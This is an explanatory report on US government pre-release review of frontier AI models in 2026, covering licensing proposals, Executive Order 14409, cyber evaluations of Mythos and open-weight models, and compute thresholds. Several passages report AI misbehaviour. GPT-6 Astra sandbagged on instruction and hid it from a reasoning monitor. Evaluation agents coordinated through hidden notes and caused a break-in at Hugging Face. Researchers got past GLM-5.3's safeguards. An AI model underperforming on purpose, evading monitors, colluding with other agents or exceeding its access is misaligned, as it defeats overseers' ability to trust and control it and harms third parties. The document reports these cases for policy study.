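# Government approval of frontier AI models before release, and its effects on security researchers and open-weight development

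## What pre-release approval is and how it arose

Pre-release review is a government's examination of an AI model before the developer releases it to the public. The strictest form, called approval or licensing, bars release until the government consents. The United States has no law requiring such consent for AI models, but during 2026 federal officials expanded their testing of new models before launch, asked one company to hold back a public release, and used export-control powers against two models already on sale. Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning a review that is legally voluntary but that developers do not feel free to refuse. It also matters to others besides the companies that build the models, above all people who use them to find and fix security flaws and developers who publish models for anyone to download.

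### Models, weights and two kinds of release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. In an advocacy article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as also building such models. In an older definition, from *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reserved the term for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise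 to write into a rule.

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer works through enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well. To answer a question, the computer converts it into numbers, runs them through the weights and converts the result back into words. Training is the expensive part, and anyone who obtains the finished file has the model's abilities without paying for training again.

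Developers release models in two ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and customers send requests through a chat page or an API, which lets other software use the model. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can record or block it, cut off the customer, or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, kept customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that staff could study attempts to get around its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

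The developer of an open-weight model puts the model's weights online for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer monitoring its use, and can train it further, including to stop it from refusing harmful requests. The developer can take down the download page but cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Many writers call such models "open-source", even when a licence restricts what people may do with them.

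### Flaws, exploits and jailbreaks

Much of the argument over review concerns computer security, and a program that opens PDF invoices can illustrate its vocabulary. An invoice may contain a picture, and the file states the picture's size. The program reserves that much memory and copies the picture in. If the program doesn't compare the stated size with the real one, a picture larger than its stated size will overwrite whatever is next to the reserved memory.

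The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to break into a system. A researcher who suspects it will often build a proof of concept, a file that shows the flaw is real while doing little harm, perhaps by making the application crash. An exploit instead arranges the spilled data so that the computer runs it as instructions, and opening the invoice then gives the attacker control of the machine. A patch adds the check and protects everyone who installs it.

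It can be a short step from a proof of concept to an exploit, and much legitimate security work falls between the two. A maintainer with many bug reports needs to know which bugs an attacker could actually use, and the surest way to find out is to try exploiting them with the same technique an attacker would use.

A capable model can do every part of this work. Developers therefore train their models to decline some requests, and many add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. A classifier should block a request for a file that takes over the PDF application. A request to find and fix bugs in the application's code is routine for programmers, but the answer can reveal the same missing check. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by disguising the first request as the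 second. Anthropic separates narrow jailbreaks, which draw out some information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Safeguards can also block too much, as many users of Fable 5 complained.

### From notification to recall

Notification is the weakest role a government can take. The developer tells officials that a model exists or is coming, perhaps with its size and the results of the company's own tests. This informs officials and gives them some time to prepare, but they cannot examine the model or delay its release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a government can either invite such disclosures or require them, as US securities law has required financial reports from companies since 1934.

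In voluntary testing, officials examine the model itself. They can try to make it write an exploit, try to jailbreak it, and tell the developer what they found, but they cannot order the developer to stop the release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, does this testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models to test before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that prefers this arrangement to a licensing law. In May 2026 the department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), faulted the earlier agreements for not making the testing transparent to the public and not including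 every frontier developer.

Under staged access, a developer gives the model to a short list of organisations, called trusted partners, before releasing it to everyone. The government can influence who is on the list and how long the others wait. A power company with early access can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool, while a security researcher who is not on the list has to wait as long as the attackers do. Officials can delay the public release by asking for a longer interval, without formally refusing it.

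Under an approval requirement, a developer cannot release a model until the government permits it, whereas under weaker measures the developer decides whether to release. The government can refuse permission or attach conditions, such as stronger safeguards, and it can withdraw permission later if the developer breaks those conditions.

In a recall, the government orders a developer to withdraw a model that people already use. With a closed model, the effect can be almost immediate. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026 and announced the shutdown of two models the same day. Recall fails once a model's weights are published, because an order could stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not disable those already on other people's computers.

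A government does not have to take these steps in order. The United States forced a recall without ever having an approval rule. Refusing a request to stage a launch, one of the milder steps, carries no legal penalty, but developers take the request more seriously when the government making it has just forced a competitor's product offline.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Proposals to license AI models reached the US Senate in 2023, some months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on May 16 before a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval could work for frontier AI, cites Altman's support for risk assessments before deployment and for licensing requirements like those common in high-risk industries. Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, also told senators that the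 country needed a licensing regime. Matheny thought that models above a certain size and capability should not circulate freely around the world. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, then proposed a framework that would require developers to maintain testing, risk management and incident reporting to hold a licence.

Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest early case for pre-release approval in July 2023. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that a licensing law would bind, although being listed did not mean that an author or their employer endorsed the whole paper. They started from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone predicting or noticing them, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread through theft and copying as well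 as deliberate publication. A licence applies before release, whereas fines punish a developer afterwards, which is little help if the harm is large or the weights are already out of the developer's control.

Pre-release approval could take the form of a deployment licence or a development licence. A deployment licence would work roughly like drug regulation, under which a company may sell a medicine only after it has passed the required tests. A development licence would apply earlier, while the company is still building the model. The argument for this more intrusive version is that a model can be stolen before launch, and that companies use models internally, or share them with small groups of testers, well before public release. Proponents cite as precedents the special certificates required for experimental aircraft and the American registration scheme for people who handle dangerous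 pathogens.

They did not ask for licensing straight away. They wrote that, for the models of 2023, licensing could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, and that it would be justified only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and lighter measures looked inadequate. They worried that a government that moved too early would lock in poor rules, and they wanted subsidies for smaller firms that might struggle to afford compliance. Much of the later disagreement is about whether those conditions now hold and who should decide.

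### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 required some AI developers to report to the government, but not to hand over their models or wait for permission. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The requirement applied to companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above the known models of the time. These companies had to report their training plans, the measures that protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The Center for American Progress counted only two main kinds of regulation for companies in the order, one for AI developers and one for cloud providers.

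President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, which ended the reporting duty. The testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not depend on that duty, and the testing continued under CAISI. For more than a year, the administration resisted any measure that seemed likely to slow AI companies.

That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws. Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. Others, according to Axios, wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes how the second view prevailed, at least on paper. In late May the White House invited technology executives to a signing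 ceremony, then cancelled it after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Trump explained that a regulatory "blocker" might make the country lose its lead over China. Twelve days after the cancellation date given in Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), Trump signed a nearly identical order that cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30. Both versions ruled out a mandatory licence.

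Few people agreed on what the order would do in practice. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said it was not really voluntary and expected officials to use the order to extend their control.

### The events of 2026 in order

- In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities, which set off the process that led to the executive order.
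- On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and sets up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities.
- On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both models off for every customer, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).
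- On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public, at the government's request.
- In early August, the White House completed the review framework without publishing it, and people briefed on its contents told reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covered closed models only; the text was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it.
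- On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on safety practices with the White House, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.
- In the first days of December, approval still had no basis in statute: the president's AI task force and company leaders had set a deadline of December 31 for hiring outside safety auditors under a nonbinding accord, as Political Wire noted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a new Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before release, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged to be in effect what the administration was already doing.

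## Why governments want to examine models before release

The case for reviewing models before release rests on four premises: the harm from a powerful model falls largely on third parties, some releases can't be undone, developers are racing one another, and early access lets defenders fix their systems before attackers gain the same ability. A government can accept some of these premises without the others, and they don't all lead to the same policy.

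### The four premises

If criminals use a new model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have bought the model, and the developer does not pay for the cancelled operations. Economists call such a cost an externality. A developer choosing a launch date will consider revenue, reputation and perhaps lawsuits, but it has little reason to count the hospital's losses in full. By itself, this is at least as good an argument for making developers pay for harm afterwards as for reviewing models before release, unless the harm is too large for a company to compensate or too hard to trace back to a model.

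The timing of a government's review matters because some effects of a release cannot be reversed. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants a say over them must have it before publication. A developer can withdraw a closed model, but that does not undo the exploits that attackers wrote with it in the meantime. This argument is much stronger for open weights than for closed models, so it gives less support to the American framework, which reportedly covers only closed ones.

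Competition between AI developers is a reason for the government to set the pace of releases instead of leaving it to each company. A developer that spends two more months on safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone took the two months. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In June OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable, and the updated model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, as Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But in April Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model off the open market, though no American law required it to. An American rule also cannot slow a Chinese competitor, the worry President Trump stated when he cancelled the first signing of the executive order.

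The head-start argument applies mainly to computer security. A model that can find a bug for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the program. Once they have fixed the bug and users have installed the fix, the attacker can no longer use the model to exploit it. Few other dangers can be addressed this way. Learning a month early that a model can help someone make a pathogen, for example, does not give defenders enough time to develop a vaccine. The argument also supports only giving defenders access first, which is a milder measure than letting governments refuse a release.

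### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

The evidence that changed minds in Washington concerned one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described about a month of tests. They mostly looked for zero-days, which are previously unreported flaws, because a model cannot have memorised those from its training data.

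The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access and asked the model, in effect, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote up what it found with a proof of concept. To keep hundreds of copies of the model from reporting the same bug, the researchers gave each copy a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then read the reports and discarded the trivial ones.

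According to Anthropic, the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest bug was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, a system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had long tested with millions of random files. But Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg bug would be hard to exploit, and the model failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it found in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

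Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then join those into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find the flaws. Two comparisons with older models show how much better it was at developing exploits.

One test used flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, all of which Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and came close another 29 times. The test environment lacked Firefox's sandbox, a barrier between a compromised web page and the rest of the computer, so the results do not show that these exploits could take over a Firefox user's machine.

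The other comparison used about a thousand open-source projects with some 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. The researchers graded the worst crash a model could cause on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each got past the second step only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten separate, fully patched targets.

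Writing exploits with the model took little skill or money. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning. One exploit chain, which gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits, and attributed the new abilities to general progress in coding and reasoning. If that is right, officials cannot identify dangerous models by their intended purpose and have to test general-purpose ones.

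Outsiders could check little of this in April. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its documents. Anthropic can later use these to prove that it held a particular file at the time, but not that the file contained anything of value. Its claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

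### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. The results, published in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, support the claim of a large jump. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model had completed any of the expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

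AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network that the first version had failed to complete.

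These networks were easier targets than many real ones. The model started inside the network, no one was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but declined to say whether it could break into well-defended ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and also judged the model a major advance in exploit development.

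By late spring, the US government had good evidence that a general-purpose model had become much better at attacking computers, but weaker evidence about what the model could do to a bank or power company with a competent security team.

### The objection from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. If criminals can get the same exploit elsewhere, withholding one model protects nobody from them and deprives defenders of a useful tool.

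Evidence for this objection appeared almost from the start. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without a Mythos-class model, and the security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself told defenders without access to Mythos Preview that they could find many hundreds of flaws with models already on sale.

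Much of this evidence is about finding bugs, though, and the sharpest change in Anthropic's tests was in exploiting them. GPT-5.5 is a better example for the critics because AISI tested it on whole attacks. But it is also a closed model with its developer's safeguards, so criminals don't have free access to that ability.

If every developer relies on this objection, two companies with equally capable models can each point to the other's release as proof that their own adds nothing, and both models go out. This is a reason to apply the same review to both, but that only works if the government can reach everyone who has such a model, which is hard when the weights are already public.

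### How far behind the open-weight models are

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave open and closed models the same security tasks and looked for the closed model that each open one matched. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the simulated networks.

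In the newest measurement, from December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and let anyone download its weights after five months, in November. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same. Neither model completed the hardest network.

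AISI's figure is in months, and it can represent a large difference in ability when closed models improve quickly. In July, American and British testers found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, scored 32.2% on a test of exploit development, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But CAISI ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, which had led the open-weight models only a month earlier. AISI's figure also doesn't account for price. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models.

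Other estimates of the lag vary with the test used. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of security benchmarks and treated Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, as the best open one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in general AI abilities at four months as of May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag.

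Researchers disagree about when open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced in September that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. On Barry's index, GLM-5.3, which came out in August, matched the closed models of about January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still behind the leading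 models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is now level with Mythos 5, so the disagreement is only over whether open models caught up with Mythos Preview a few months earlier or later.

### What 30 or 90 days amounts to

Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The draft the White House dropped in May would have given it 90. One way to judge these periods is by how much frontier models improve during them. METR, a research non-profit, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work.

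If the longest time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.21 in 30 days and 1.77 in 90 days. METR put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, so at that rate the best model would reach about 33 hours after 30 days and 48 hours after 90.

| Period | Length | Growth of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under the signed order | 30 days | 21% |
| Early access under the dropped draft | 90 days | 77% |
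| Open-weight gap, low estimate | 4 months | 116% |
| Anthropic's longest wait before publishing a flaw | 135 days | 135% |
| Open-weight gap, high estimate | 7 months | 285% |

A 30-day review takes up between a seventh and a quarter of the gap that AISI measured, and a 90-day review takes up between two-fifths and three-quarters. If a developer's new model would be four months ahead of any open-weight model today, its lead would shrink to three months after a 30-day review and one month after a 90-day review. With only a month's lead, the launch would add little to what attackers are about to have anyway. A long review can therefore remove much of the marginal risk that justified it, along with most of the developer's advantage.

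Defenders who get the model on the first day of review have a head start on attackers, and its length depends heavily on the model's safeguards. If the safeguards hold after the public launch, attackers have to wait for an open-weight equivalent, and defenders have the whole four months. If someone jailbreaks the model on launch day, a 30-day review gives defenders only 30 days. Good safeguards may therefore help defenders more than an extra two months of review.

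How these figures compare with patching times depends on the software. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, so a 30-day window allows about four releases. Other software is updated much more slowly. Anthropic keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days after reporting it, plus another 45, to give the maintainer time to publish a fix. The 30 days in the signed order cover only a third of the basic 90-day period. A maintainer who used all 135 days would publish the fix after an open-weight model four months behind had caught up, and users would still have to install it.

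The calculation relies on METR's tasks, which are mostly software engineering, not hacking. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon for security tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, which would mean growth of 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than that trend. A smooth curve also hides sudden jumps, and a jump like the one from 2 Firefox exploits to 181 within a window matters far more to defenders than a one-fifth increase in the average horizon. A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into more harm.

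The example also uses a fixed arrival date for open-weight models. But some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, and they might have to start later if the stronger models are released to the public later. A review adds less delay than the table shows if it happens alongside tests the developer would have run anyway.

### When a head start helps

By September, the organisations that received Mythos Preview early through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. These discoveries protect users only once someone fixes the flaws. Checking reports was already slow in April, when Anthropic paid professionals to validate the most serious ones before sending them on, to avoid overloading maintainers. Early access is therefore most useful when the partners who receive the model can also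 write and ship fixes, rather than only send another report to a volunteer who already has hundreds.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Open-source projects often publish corrected code before users receive the update, and anyone who compares it with the old code can see where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this interval, known as the patch gap. They gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each of six recent Firefox versions came out.

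GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox. It built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including setting up a realistic test environment. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Besides the fixes, the attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second flaw that nobody had made public. Mozilla patched it in late October. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about the same in total but failed.

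Weekly updates are too slow against an attacker who needs two days. If defenders with early access find thousands of bugs and publish the fixes piecemeal, each fix gives attackers a clue that even an older open-weight model may be good enough to use. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is easier for a company with closed code than for volunteers who do all their work in public. Closed code offers only partial protection, since Mythos has worked out fixes from compiled Windows programs.

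A head start therefore helps most when the software updates itself, its maintainers are among the first to get the model and can keep a fix quiet for a few days, and attackers don't already have access to an equally capable model. Browsers and large cloud services come close to meeting these conditions. A head start does much less for a hospital running old equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports. The hospital might learn of a flaw 30 or 90 days early, but with no patch to install, it could only disconnect the machine or restrict access to it in other ways.

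## Which models are reviewed and what the review tests

A government cannot examine every AI model, and most could not help anyone attack a hospital, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to review. Laws and proposals have based the choice on the amount of computing used in training, the model's measured abilities, or how it compares with the best models available at the time. Each rule misses some dangerous models or selects some harmless ones.

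### Choosing by training compute

A compute threshold counts the additions and multiplications that computers perform to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. For each parameter and token, the computer uses about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

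6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, but only about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Exceeding either threshold gives the developer extra duties, but neither law requires government approval before the model is released.

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate compute before training starts and because it depends on expensive hardware, as AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. De Mooy also lists three weaknesses. A developer can plan a training run to stay just under the threshold. Better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations. A little further training can change what a finished model can do without adding much to its total compute.

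Figures that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 suggest that a threshold of 10^26 training operations is too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares ways of tracking how fast models improve. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 instead, although it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it believes its training is more efficient.

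The disclosure covers most but not all Claude models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the compute count includes training done after pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Mythos and Fable could still have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, California's threshold would have covered the models that alarmed officials in Washington but missed models trained with less compute that also advanced the frontier. Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because developers usually keep their compute figures secret from competitors.

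### Choosing by ability or by rank

Measured ability is closer to what officials worry about. Testers give the model hacking tasks, and the government reviews it if its score passes a set level. But a model cannot be tested before it is trained, so a company planning a training run cannot be sure whether the resulting model will need a review.

Scores can also be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of its own tests, warns that the result may be inflated because the flaws could have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different old flaw and used that to break in.

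A score can also be too low because the model refused to answer some questions. On one biology test, OpenAI treats 80%, the level of an expert consensus, as a warning line. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The monitor had caught nearly all of those given by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These experiments show that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

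Comparing a new model with today's best ones avoids setting a numerical threshold that will soon be out of date. It also fits the argument from marginal risk, because a model that can do nothing new adds little danger. But marginal risk depends on the best model that attackers can already use, which may not be the best one that exists. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the open market in April. If a second company had then sold an equally capable model to the public, the release would have added a great deal of risk even though the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview.

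The table applies each rule to four invented models.

| Hypothetical model | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? | High hacking score? | Among today's best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient new model, 6 × 10^25 operations, best at writing exploits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Video generator, 2 × 10^26 operations, cannot write code | Yes | Yes | No | Only if video counts |
| Equal of Mythos Preview, a year later, 4 × 10^25 operations | Yes | No | Yes | No |
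| Small model with extra training in hacking, 8 × 10^24 operations | No | No | Yes | No |

Only the hacking test sorts all four correctly, but running it on every small model would be slow and expensive. A sensible compromise is to test models above a low compute threshold and use the results to decide which to review, with some way of noticing smaller models that a developer has trained for hacking. De Mooy similarly suggests combining a public screen based on compute or capability with tests for dangerous abilities and checks for important changes after the main training.

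### Section 3 of the executive order

Executive Order 14409 covers models based on their measured hacking ability and makes the measurement secret. Section 3 directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a "classified benchmarking process" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, while CISA helps protect civilian ones. The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

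The order covers no other danger, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, although the department's testing body, CAISI, had been examining new models since 2024. In May the intelligence agencies and the department disagreed about who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post story cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency in charge, argued that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

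Under the voluntary framework in the next part of section 3, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose trusted partners. The last part states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the system covers little if major developers decline to take part.

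A developer can decline to hand over a model but has no say in whether the NSA labels it. Breaking Defense (2026) described the agency's oversight as the part of the system with no opt-out. It quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the free-market Abundance Institute, who objected that a developer can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The agency still needs access to a model to test it. Only the developer can provide that access before release, but afterwards officials could buy it like any other customer. Refusing to cooperate would therefore delay a label more than prevent it. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

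A developer knows before the review that the test concerns hacking and who will make the decision. It doesn't know the tasks or the pass mark, and it learns its own result only if officials consider that appropriate. It can guess the result from its own tests. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" if it can write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. But nothing in the order ties the government's threshold to OpenAI's rating.

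The government has good reason to keep the tasks secret, because a classified test is much less likely to leak into training data. ExploitBench shows what can happen to a public test once its answers circulate. Hiding the threshold is harder to justify. De Mooy notes that export-control rules have for decades published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that require a licence, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A public description of the hacking abilities that trigger a review would serve the same purpose, though less precisely than a key length.

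### A model's path through the review

The order and an August 4 White House briefing for companies describe the review procedure. The developer first contacts the government. In July companies were unsure how early to do this, and at the briefing officials encouraged them to submit models as close to launch as possible instead of early versions.

Testing a nearly finished model gives more useful results, because further training can change both its abilities and its safeguards. But a review that waits until a model is ready to launch would start too late to prevent accidents during internal testing. In May, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was using to evaluate an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository and went on to coordinate their work. This led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as Nolan (2026) recounts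 in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

The order calls for protections once the government has the model, covering confidentiality, computer security, insider threats and intellectual property, with limits on how officials use and disclose what they receive. The Congressional Research Service warned that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. At the August briefing, companies heard that models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of everyone who used them. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

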